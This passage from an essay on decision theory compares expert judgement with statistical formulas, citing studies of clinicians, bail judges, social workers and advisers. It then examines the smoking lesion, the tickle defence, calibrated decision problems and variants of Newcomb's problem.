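By contrast, a psychologist might expect a patient to give up therapy because of an odd answer on an inkblot test. A colleague might interpret the answer differently. Any link between the answer and giving up therapy is weak, may hold only for some patients, and depends on a theory that many psychologists reject. Meehl concluded that we should overrule a formula when the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

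### The patient Jones

Many real cases are harder to classify. Grove and Meehl imagine a depressed patient called Jones. In one good study, treatment succeeded for 80% of patients with his three symptoms. Another study covers only one of the symptoms but divides patients by age or number of earlier episodes. Like the Jones in Suppes's example, he belongs to two groups that may have different rates, but here nobody has a figure for patients in both.

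More data would help only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 groups, and many of those groups will contain too few people to give a reliable figure. Anyone who builds a formula therefore has to leave out some facts, including some that are very rare but decisive when they occur.

Grove and Meehl take this seriously as an argument for clinical judgement, because facts that are individually rare can together affect many patients. If there are 200 such facts, each present in one patient in a thousand and independent of the others, about 18% of patients will have at least one. If clinicians could reliably recognise these patients, it would be bad advice to overrule the formula only "very seldom".

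### How reliable an exception has to be

Suppose that, instead of a broken leg, we learn that the professor looked tired this afternoon. He looks tired on 60% of the days when he stays in and on 20% of the days when he goes to the cinema. Then

P(stays in | tired) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

His tiredness is relevant and should make us less confident that he will go, lowering our credence from 0.90 to 0.75. But if we have to predict whether he will go, we should still predict that he will.

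To justify the opposite prediction, a sign has to make staying in more likely than going. This requires

P(sign | stays in) / P(sign | goes) > 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

The ratio is only 3 for tiredness but enormous for a hip cast, because people in hip casts hardly ever go to the cinema.

The required ratio rises quickly as the formula's probability approaches 1. The table below is for an expert who spots 80% of the real exceptions. The last column gives the highest false-alarm rate, among people who do what the formula predicts, at which overruling is still worthwhile.

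| Formula's probability | Ratio needed | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 53% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 27% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 8.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.8% |

An expert with a false-alarm rate of 20% can introduce more mistakes than she corrects. Suppose the formula correctly gives 0.90 for each of 1,000 people, so that 900 go to the cinema and 100 stay in. The expert spots 80 of the 100, but she also picks out 180 of the 900. If she overrules the formula in all 260 cases, she corrects 80 mistakes and makes 180 new ones, and the share of correct predictions falls from 90% to 80%. She may still be pleased with her record if she counts only the 80 mistakes she prevented. Grove and Meehl think clinicians make this error when they defend their exceptions.

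Some mistakes in the doctor's treatment table are worse than others, though so far we have assumed that all mistakes are equally bad. If the table's figures describe patients without the allergy, she should not treat a patient when she thinks the probability of an allergy is above about 8%. Suppose that 2% of patients are allergic, and that 90% of allergic patients and 10% of the others say they are allergic. A patient who says so is allergic with probability 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 0.16. Treating this patient is worth 63 and not treating is worth 70, so the doctor should overrule the table even though the patient probably isn't allergic.

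### Experts against formulas

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of is a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists, who had access to all 21 factors, also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

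In 1943 Theodore Sarbin gave the experts more of an advantage. His equation predicted college grades from only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus more test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

By 1957 Meehl had found 27 comparisons of formulas with experts. The formula was clearly more accurate in 17 and about equal in the other 10. Grove and Meehl report a later analysis of 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure, in which a difference counted only if it was about as large as 60% correct versus 50%. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the remaining 64. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*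 (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) examined 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and also found formulas somewhat more accurate, with a 13% advantage in the most rigorous studies.

In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more information than the experts. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) point out in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that lack of information therefore can't explain the experts' losses, but that their wins may have come either from combining facts better or just from having an important fact that a formula could also have used.

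Some of the exceptions in medicine are ambiguous in this way. In one study, a specialist who had examined patients in intensive care predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system did. The specialist may have noticed something useful that the system didn't record. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than clinical judgement did.

One reason extra information helps so little is that it may not distinguish between the cases. At the University of Oregon, Robyn Dawes introduced a formula for screening applicants to a graduate programme in psychology. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed, but he secretly included some who had failed and had strengths that the formula ignored. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, another applicant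 had a comparable strength and had also passed the screening.

Experts can also have useful information and combine it badly. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists rated biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, on nine features and gave each biopsy an overall severity rating. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings predicted survival modestly well.

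In the few experiments that Dawes and colleagues describe, experts who saw the formula's prediction and could change it were less accurate than the formula alone. In one experiment, researchers asked people to pick the winners of an annual award for the most valuable baseball player, and told them that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Everyone could have scored 70% by always picking that candidate. People who knew a lot about baseball followed this rule less often than people who didn't, and did worse.

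### What the averages hide

Grove and Meehl use these results to argue that experts' exceptions tend to be wrong. When an expert and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If the experts were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and in these studies they usually aren't.

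They also note that this argument is limited, because many disagreements don't involve a fact the formula omits. The expert may give the wrong weight to a fact the formula also uses, or weigh it differently from one day to the next. These disagreements could outnumber the few in which the expert is right to overrule the formula.

For example, suppose a formula is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, and an expert disagrees with it in 200. In 20 of these, she has noticed a fact the formula omits, such as a broken leg, and she is right in 18. In the other 180, she disagrees because she weights the facts inconsistently, and she is right in 70. The table shows what happens if she changes her habits.

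| How the expert decides | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| As she does now | 676 |
| Stops making broken-leg exceptions but changes nothing else | 660 |
| Makes only the broken-leg exceptions and otherwise follows the formula | 716 |
| Always follows the formula | 700 |

Telling an expert that exceptions are usually wrong could make her decisions worse, if she stops making the good exceptions but still weighs the facts inconsistently. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the effects of exceptions from those of inconsistent weighting.

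### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Overrides are hard to study directly because an override can prevent the outcome that would show whether it was right. If a judge detains someone whom a formula would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found a way around this problem for bail decisions in a large American city.

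In the court system that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime. They receive a report with risk scores and an algorithm's recommendation, along with information the algorithm doesn't use, such as details of the charge and signs of mental illness. They usually decide from this report, before the hearing. The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overruled the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

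Some judges overrule the algorithm because they are more lenient than its designers, which doesn't show they misjudged anyone's risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, for instance, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

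This required knowing how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned a judge more or less at random, so different judges see similar people. For each level of risk, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate among defendants at or below that level against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group. Many judges' release rates were already close to 100%, so the researchers didn't have to extend the trend far.

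They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if all were released, which is lower than the 15.9% rate among the defendants the judges actually released.

After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimated that about 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The standard errors were 6 percentage points for the 90% and 14 for the 69%. The estimates for individual judges were usually too imprecise to show how well a particular judge had done.

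The judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime more than missed court dates. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges. The two groups had similar experience and political affiliations, although the better judges were less likely to be former police officers. Both groups used the algorithm's facts in nearly the same way. The researchers then built a model of each group that predicted its decisions from those facts alone. The better judges did better than their model and the worse judges did worse than theirs, so information the algorithm lacked seems to have helped one group and misled the other.

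The worse judges were more reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates hardly changed. In a survey about when to require bail money, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could pay.

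Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive. They had to use a loose cutoff, counting a judge as one of the better ones if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 0.9. They also assessed all of a judge's departures from the algorithm together, so a judge who did badly overall may still have been right to overrule it in a few broken-leg cases.

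### Social workers who know what a score omits

Extra information was more useful in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial in a Colorado county. Teams of social workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall.

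The score is based largely on the family's history and omits the allegation the team is discussing. The workers knew this, and their training included examples in which the allegation should determine whether the team investigates. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history with the agency. A long history may give another child a high score, but the team should not investigate if what the caller describes doesn't legally count as abuse or neglect.

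The teams got better at choosing whom to investigate, although they didn't start investigating more of the children with high scores. Among the children they investigated, the share found to have injuries rose from 6% to about 11%. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the current allegation meant given that history. The teams' notes contain some evidence for this.

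Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone. They couldn't test this directly because leaving the decisions to an algorithm was neither legal nor practical. This estimate therefore depends more on their assumptions than the fall in injuries does.

### Testing whether an expert knows something more

An expert can have information that a formula lacks and still make more mistakes. Suppose 100 emergency patients have the same values for every variable in a formula, and 20 of them need to stay in hospital. If the hospital follows the formula, it sends all 100 home and makes 20 mistakes. A doctor who overrules the formula admits 40 of them, including 14 of the 20 who need to stay. The doctor makes 32 mistakes, admitting 26 patients who could have gone home and sending home 6 who needed to stay.

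Of the patients she admits, 35% need admission, compared with 10% of those she sends home. She must be noticing something that isn't in the formula. But she makes 32 mistakes, sending home 6 patients who should stay and admitting 26 who don't need to.

Alur and colleagues developed a statistical test for whether an expert uses information that an algorithm lacks. They pair cases that are identical, or nearly so, in everything the algorithm can use. They then swap the expert's predictions within randomly chosen pairs, and repeat this many times. If her real predictions match the outcomes better than nearly all the shuffled versions, she is probably using something the algorithm doesn't have. In a study of emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, the doctors passed this test, even though a standard screening score was arguably more accurate.

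Whether the doctor in the example does worse than the formula depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly sending someone home is three times as bad as admitting someone unnecessarily, her 6 wrongful discharges and 26 unnecessary admissions add up to a harm of 3 × 6 + 26 = 44, and the formula's 20 wrongful discharges add up to 3 × 20 = 60. Her mistakes then do less harm than the formula's, even though she makes more of them. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between doctors and diagnostic rules probably come from how readily each diagnoses a disease, so the better method depends on the benefits and harms of the diagnoses.

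In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University, who used algorithmic warnings to identify students at risk. At each of 5,269 meetings, the advisers recorded what they did from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule. The researchers tested whether each intervention was still related to students' later grades, or to whether they stayed enrolled, after accounting for the data an algorithm could have used. Five interventions passed, and they made up about two thirds of everything the advisers did.

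Passing the test means less here than for predictions, because advice can change the outcome. If an adviser tossed a coin to decide which students to send to a tutor, and tutoring worked, her choices would be related to their grades even though she knew nothing special about them. Conversely, an adviser who helps students with serious family problems may appear to be harming them, because their grades stay below average.

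Schechtman and colleagues count an intervention as "expertly targeted" only if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and the circumstances she knew about make it more helpful. They prove that no amount of data on students' records, interventions and outcomes can establish all three conditions without further assumptions, so they also read the advisers' comments. One adviser found a schedule with classrooms close together for a student whose medical condition made it hard to walk far. The comments are evidence that advisers used such information, but we can't tell from them how much of the students' success was due to it.

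### Rare facts and decisions without a score

Good's theorem assumes that people use extra information correctly, so it doesn't settle whether they do. Most of the bail judges would have done better to follow the algorithm, even though the reports in front of them contained relevant facts that it didn't use.

Dawes and colleagues recommend adding to the formula whatever the expert considers important, including her own impressions, and checking whether the predictions improve. This works for facts that come up often. A clinic that sees 2,000 patients a year will see about two with a condition that affects one in a thousand, so it would need many years to measure the condition's effect. For such patients, the doctor has to rely on what people know from elsewhere, as we do with broken legs.

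The studies also test formulas under favourable conditions that many decisions lack. They mostly cover large numbers of similar cases with an outcome that someone can score, and the computer scientist Benjamin Recht argues that formulas win on average because they are designed to improve average scores. Angelova and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges a single aim in those decisions. Judges may have several aims when they sentence offenders, so a judge who departs from a prediction of reoffending may be pursuing an aim other than preventing reoffending.

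When a new disease appears, a formula based on past patients may fail, and nobody yet knows whether the experts will do any better. The finding about bail judges provides very little evidence about decisions in such new circumstances. It doesn't mean that an expert who departs from an old formula has a 90% chance of being wrong.

Meehl's four reasons are still useful when there is no score to check. A documented allergy to the drug is much like a broken leg, since the doctor can verify it and knows what the drug would do. A feeling that this patient is "not the type" to benefit is more like the inkblot. She could record each time she acts on such a feeling and see how often she was right, as Grove and Meehl suggest clinicians do with their predictions. But if the feeling leads her to withhold the drug, she won't find out whether it would have worked.

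## Thought experiments whose stated facts the agent could not believe

A judge who doubts a formula can try to find out more about the defendant, but a reader of a thought experiment has nothing further to find out. The author stipulates certain facts, such as that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and they hold in the case because the author says so. A reader who finds a stipulation hard to believe may want to correct it from general knowledge, as the doctor corrects her treatment table, but decision theorists usually tell readers not to.

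### Why accept a stipulation

Someone might respond to the case of the trapped miners by saying that he would shout down both shafts and listen for an answer. That reply doesn't address the question the case was meant to raise, which is whether the right act can be one that you know isn't best given all the facts. Adding that the pumps are too loud for him to hear an answer rules out the reply and leaves the case as interesting as before.

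Stipulations also separate things that normally occur together. In reality, smoking both causes cancer and is a sign of it, so the cancer is a reason against smoking under both causal and evidential decision theory. To find out which theory is right, we need a case in which smoking is only a sign of cancer.

Such a case may still matter to decision theory even though nobody will ever face it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that decision theory should address all possible decision problems, not only realistic ones. Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by Arif Ahmed, argues that evidential decision theory has a problem if it gives clearly bad advice in any scenario we can coherently imagine.

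Schwarz also shows that an odd stipulation can be easier to believe than it seems. Newcomb's problem requires only that the agent believe in the predictor, who need not exist. Suppose you have just swallowed a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. A man shows you $10 in a transparent box and a second, opaque box, and says that your favourite charity will get whatever you take. He says that he made you the same offer yesterday, also after a pill, and that today he put $1,000 in the opaque box only if you took that box alone yesterday. You have often seen him predict other people's choices correctly. Schwarz thinks many people would be more than 80% confident that the man was telling the truth. Much lower confidence would be enough, because evidential decision theory favours taking the opaque box alone if doing so makes the $1,000 more likely by over one percentage point.

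A thought experiment may stipulate facts that are merely unlikely, or facts that can't all be true. A commenter on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* defends extreme thought experiments but rejects inconsistent ones, since any answer follows from a contradiction. Some cases are harder to classify because their stipulations are consistent with each other but conflict with what the agent knows about herself.

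### The smoking lesion

The first section's example of a gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke goes back to the 1950s, when the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. *Rational Decision Theory*, a 1983 dissertation, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to theories like Richard Jeffrey's. In many versions of the problem, the common cause is a lesion instead of a gene.

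Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and 90% of them feel an urge to smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among people who feel the urge, 80% smoke, compared with 10% of those who don't feel it. The table shows the expected numbers for 1,000 people.

| | Lesion | No lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 144 | 64 | 69% |
| Urge, doesn't smoke | 36 | 16 | 69% |
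| No urge, smokes | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| No urge, doesn't smoke | 18 | 648 | 3% |

Altogether, 146 of the 282 smokers have the lesion, or about 52%, compared with 54 of the 718 non-smokers, or about 7.5%. For simplicity, suppose everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. As in the first section, smoking adds 1 unit of utility and cancer subtracts 10.

An evidential decision theorist who knows only the overall figures for smokers and non-smokers will value smoking at 1 − 10 × 0.52 = −4.2 and abstaining at −10 × 0.075 = −0.75, so she will abstain. A causal decision theorist will smoke, because smoking can't affect the lesion and is worth 1 unit more whether or not she has it.

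Now suppose that the evidential decision theorist notices that she has the urge. Her credence in the lesion should rise to

P(lesion | urge) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

This is very bad news, but smoking doesn't make it worse. In the top two rows of the table, 69% of people have the lesion whether or not they smoke, because the lesion affects smoking only through the urge. Smoking is now worth 1 − 6.9 = −5.9 and abstaining is worth −6.9, so she should smoke.

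This is the tickle defence from the first section. A critic may reply that appealing to the urge is like shouting down the mine shafts, and that the author can stipulate that the agent doesn't know whether she has the urge. The defence then depends on whether a rational agent could be that ignorant of her own urges.

### Does she know what she wants?

The tickle defence has two premises: the lesion causes smoking only by causing a desire to smoke, and the agent knows what she desires.

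Bas van Fraassen challenged the first premise with a case in which the faulty gene affects whether people who intend to smoke do so. Suppose 95% of people with the gene carry out the intention, but only 50% of people without the gene do. If 20% of people have the gene, someone who tries to smoke and succeeds should raise her credence that she has it from 0.2 to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.40), or about 0.32. Ahmed answers that her real choice was whether to try, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. Her success is evidence of it, but she has already decided by the time she learns that she succeeded. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed.

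Schwarz is more worried about the second premise. Ahmed suggests that someone who didn't know her own credences and utilities couldn't apply a decision theory. Schwarz replies that a theory requires her only to choose the act that is best by her actual credences and utilities, which she might do reliably without knowing what they are. According to many psychological theories, people act on desires they are unaware of.

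Perhaps she would discover her desire by deliberating, since she can infer that she wants to smoke as she becomes confident that she will. Schwarz objects that while she is undecided, smoking would still be bad news. Once she is certain that she will smoke, smoking is no longer news, but she has already made up her mind, and the evidential value of abstaining is undefined because she gives abstaining a probability of 0.

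To show what ignorance of one's desires might involve, Schwarz offers a more detailed version of the case, in which the gene causes a desire so strong that people with it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene but don't know that. You slightly prefer smoking to not smoking and strongly prefer not to get cancer. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would show that you don't have it. If half of the people without the gene also smoke, your credence in the gene given that you smoke is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. On the earlier utilities, smoking is worth 1 − 10/3, or about −2.3, and abstaining is worth 0. Under evidential decision theory, you should therefore give up a harmless pleasure. Schwarz thinks the scenario looks coherent, though he isn't fully convinced.

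### Learning about oneself by deliberating

The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to avoid relying on any particular urge. He assumed that a common cause leads a rational person to act by giving her credences and utilities that make the act seem best. If she knew those credences and utilities, she would learn nothing more about the cause from her act. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle. If Eells is right, evidential decision theory recommends smoking, and also taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

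Skyrms found a difficulty in how the agent is supposed to reach this knowledge. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains it for Newcomb's problem, but the smoking lesion also illustrates it. Suppose the agent can't feel the urge directly and learns about her desires by noticing which act she is inclined towards. Skyrms assumes that she leans further towards whichever act currently looks better, and that her act gives her less evidence about the lesion as she becomes surer what she will do.

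At first, the probability of the lesion is 44 percentage points higher if she smokes than if she abstains. Smoking looks better only if this gap is below 10 points, since 10 × 0.1 equals the 1 unit she gains by smoking. She therefore leans towards abstaining, and the gap shrinks. When it reaches 10 points, the two acts look equally good. If she leaned any further towards abstaining, smoking would look better and she would lean back. She therefore remains almost sure that she will abstain but never fully decides.

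Huttegger thinks she has no reason to stop there. While a gap remains, her act would give her evidence about herself that she hasn't yet taken into account. If she keeps learning about her own attitudes while the acts are tied, the gap will shrink further and smoking will start to look better. In his model of Newcomb's problem, such a deliberator may lean towards taking one box at first but eventually becomes certain that she will take both.

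His model assumes that deliberation can close the gap. That assumption may fail if the agent believes that something other than her credences, utilities and the decision rule she accepts affects what she does. Huttegger says such an agent does not regard herself as acting with integrity. If a predictor knows about the hidden influence and she doesn't, her act can remain evidence of the prediction however long she deliberates.

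### Lewis's reply

David Lewis accepted in 1981 that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also cover what is rational for an agent who is only partly rational. Such an agent's choices may be influenced by something besides her beliefs and desires, or she may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before she acts.

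Huttegger answers that one could make the same complaint about causal decision theory, which requires an agent to weigh every relevant causal relationship. He argues that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, whether or not real people can follow them. He adds that an agent can have access to her own beliefs without being able to put them into words.

This seems a fair way to compare ideals, but it doesn't help someone who needs advice, because the tickle defence can require a lot of self-knowledge. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that she has the urge, and the urge affects her as it affects other people. If she abstains, her credence that she has the urge should fall to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.09), or about 0.67, and her credence in the lesion to about 0.47. If she smokes, her credence in the lesion should be about 0.68. Abstaining is then worth −4.7 and smoking −5.8, so she should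 still abstain under evidential decision theory. On these figures, she has to be about 96% sure of her urge before smoking is worth more than abstaining.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Howard Sobel also objected that even when evidential decision theory gives the right recommendation, it does not do so for the right reasons. The evidential decision theorist who has the urge to smoke does so because abstaining would no longer be good news, whereas the causal decision theorist never counted good news as a reason to abstain.

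### Putting an agent into the problem

The agent may know which decision theory she follows, as well as knowing about her urge. If she knows her theory, the statistics become hard to believe.

A proposal from 2026 addresses this by changing the definition of a decision problem. The usual specification of an agent's credences, utilities and available acts becomes a "decision-point". A decision procedure chooses an act at each decision-point, and a decision problem determines what happens when we put a given procedure into it:

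decision procedure: decision-point → act

decision problem: decision procedure → world

The second function may involve chance. It can call the procedure more than once, including on situations that never arise, but it has no access to the procedure's internal workings. A decision problem is calibrated for a procedure if the probabilities the problem gives the agent match what happens when that procedure is used.

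If everyone in the smoking lesion problem follows causal decision theory and has the stated utilities, everyone smokes, with or without the lesion. If everyone instead accepts the stated probabilities and follows evidential decision theory, nobody smokes.

| Population | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| As the problem statement describes | 52% | 7.5% |
| Everyone follows causal decision theory | 20% | There are no non-smokers |
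| Everyone follows evidential decision theory | There are no smokers | 20% |

Neither population has the correlation that the problem statement describes. That correlation must come from people who choose in some other way, for instance by giving in to the urge.

A lone causal decision theorist among ordinary smokers has the same problem. She can believe the statistics about other people, but if she knows she would smoke with or without the lesion, she can't believe that her own smoking is evidence of it. So she has to reject either the statistics or the claim that they apply to her.

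We could restore the correlation by letting the lesion change people's utilities, as in Schwarz's more detailed version. But then an agent who knows her own utilities would have good evidence about whether she has the lesion, and the tickle defence would apply again. To avoid this, we would have to design an agent that can't tell what it wants, which a designer could reasonably refuse to do.

Evidential decision theory can't evaluate an act that has a probability of 0. One solution is to suppose that everyone occasionally does the opposite of what they intended. If 1% of people who decide to abstain smoke by accident, 20% of these accidental smokers will have the lesion, the same as everyone else. An evidential decision theorist with calibrated credences would then see that smoking isn't bad news, and would smoke. This assumes that the lesion doesn't affect who has accidents, though in van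 Fraassen's case it does.

If an agent following a decision procedure could never face a problem as described, it seems unfair to criticise the procedure for what it would recommend there. That impossibility may even be an advantage of the procedure, though it sometimes results from a flaw in the procedure. The problem can still be a useful test of other procedures whose followers could face it.

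Lewis would presumably resist this conclusion, because he wanted advice for agents who are wrong about themselves. An adviser has to start with the person who asks, even though a designer would have no reason to give an agent false beliefs about its own behaviour. A smoker who really has the stated credences still needs to know what to do, and we can ask which act is best given those credences. But we can't treat what happens to her as evidence about how well a population of causal or evidential decision theorists would fare.

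Calibration isn't fully realistic either. People can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances, and conditioning on evidence doesn't guarantee that they will ever be right. Still, it is reasonable to expect people to learn from their own behavior. A woman who has smoked at every opportunity for twenty years should already know that she is someone who smokes before she lights another cigarette.

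James Joyce gives a reason not to reject every problem in which acts and states are strongly correlated. He holds that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about what she will do on the evidence she had beforehand, because her decision gives her new evidence. He concludes that Newcomb's problem can be a genuine decision despite the predictor's record.

### A full box that some people never see

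In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see into both boxes. The small box contains $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected that you would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise left it empty. You see that the large box is full. Should you take both boxes or only the large one?

If you can see what is in the boxes, evidential decision theory agrees with causal decision theory that you should take both. But if the predictor is perfect, nobody who would take both ever sees the large box full. So someone who knows they follow one of these theories should be as puzzled by a full large box as the causal decision theorist is by the smoking statistics.

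Unlike the smoking lesion, the transparent problem lets us put in any procedure and work out what happens without contradiction. The predictor first works out what the procedure would do on seeing a full box. If it would take both boxes, the predictor leaves the large box empty, and the agent sees this and takes the $1,000. If it would leave the small box, the predictor fills the large one, and the agent sees the million and takes it. In the smoking lesion, the stated correlation can't hold if everyone in the population follows causal decision theory.

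The 2026 proposal offers two definitions of calibration, which treat this case differently. In observation calibration, the problem gives the agent an observation each time it consults the procedure, and the agent remembers nothing from earlier consultations. Her credence in any claim X must then be

credence(X) = P(X | observation)

where P is the probability in the world that the procedure produces. If an observation has a probability of 0, the requirement doesn't apply to it. A procedure that takes both boxes never really sees the large box full, so the transparent problem passes. The predictor may ask about a full box even though there won't be one. The smoking lesion fails for causal decision theory, because the agent's situation does arise and the probabilities she has been given are wrong.

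Subjective-state calibration is stricter about hypothetical questions. It requires an agent's credences to match how often things are true across all the occasions on which she is consulted in a given state of mind, including those that the predictor only imagines. An agent who is certain that she sees a full box fails this test, because the predictor also consults her when there is no full box. She should believe only that she seems to see one, and give some credence to being part of the predictor's calculation.

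This can change the advice of causal decision theory. Let h be her credence that she is in the calculation, and suppose that she cares only about how much the real person gets. If she is in the calculation, leaving the small box causes the predictor to fill the large one, which gains the real person at least $999,000. If she is the real person, leaving it loses $1,000. She should therefore leave it if

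999,000h > 1,000(1 − h)

which is true whenever h is above 0.001. For an agent who would leave the small box, the apparent full box occurs once in the calculation and once in reality, so on the simplest way of counting, h is 1/2. There are rival ways of counting such occasions, and having to choose one is a drawback of this definition.

Some readers of the proposal thought the smoking problem was better defined than the transparent one. The correlation between smoking and cancer is imperfect, so a person can have a strong urge to smoke and still resist it. But if an honest and perfect predictor has filled the large box, they argued, taking both boxes contradicts the problem and perhaps shouldn't count as an available act, which leaves the agent nothing to decide. I think this sets too strict a standard for an available act. Nothing prevents the agent from reaching for the small box, and the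 predictor fills the large one only because she wouldn't.

The dispute over consistency disappears if the predictor is only 99% accurate, because one in a hundred of the people who would take both boxes then sees a full large box. If everyone who sees an empty large box takes the small one, people who would leave the small box when the large one is full get $990,010 on average. People who would take both get $11,000 on average. Yet anyone looking at a full large box still gets $1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz replies to his critics that his cases involve fallible predictors, so nothing in them is impossible. He holds that how a person came to be in a situation is generally irrelevant to what she should do in it, while defenders of updateless choice would judge the whole policy. Calibration can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can now accept the problem as stated.

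### When someone lies to the agent

The agent can also have false beliefs about her situation because somebody deceives her. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* discusses Newcomb's Revenge, in which an agent may take or leave $1,000. A predictor also gives her $1,000,000 if she would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. An agent who would take one box there seems to lose $1,000,000 for following her theory.

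The predictor simulates you to find out what you would do, and the simulated agent believes it is facing the ordinary problem. If that agent knew it might be part of the Revenge, it could take both boxes too. The essay then describes the opposite case, Newcomb's Apology, in which the predictor gives the million to people who would take one box in the ordinary problem.

| | Would take one box in Newcomb's problem | Would take both |
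|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Revenge and Apology are equally likely, they cancel out, and only the honest problem favours one type of person. The essay concludes that we should compare theories on problems without such deception, because the right lie can make even a ridiculous theory win. Suppose someone tells you that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what causal decision theory recommends, gets the $10.

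Several commenters object to this restriction. One points out that a simulation that knew it was a simulation would be a poor guide to what the real person would do. The author answers that the simulation needs to know only that it might be a simulation, which is also all the real person knows. The commenter then asks why an AI system, which might well face such predictors, should assume its priors about them are accurate.

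I don't think the symmetry argument resolves that last point. Every lie has an opposite, but the two may not be equally likely, just as unforeseen effects may not cancel out. An agent with evidence that Revenge is more common than Apology should use that evidence.

Comparing decision theories only on problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate isn't a neutral test either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that their functional decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, does at least as well as its rivals on "fair" problems. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do in the problem. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair by this standard, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

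Deceptive problems can still test whether people use what they know about whoever is offering the choice. In the example with options A and B, let p be your credence that the speaker has swapped the payoffs. Option A is worth 10(1 − p) and option B is worth 10p, so you should choose B if p is above 1/2. Choosing A is a mistake if you have watched him swap the payoffs in eight of his last ten games. But if you have no reason to suspect him, A is the best choice given your information, even though you get nothing.

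## Whether to revise a policy when an unforeseen possibility appears

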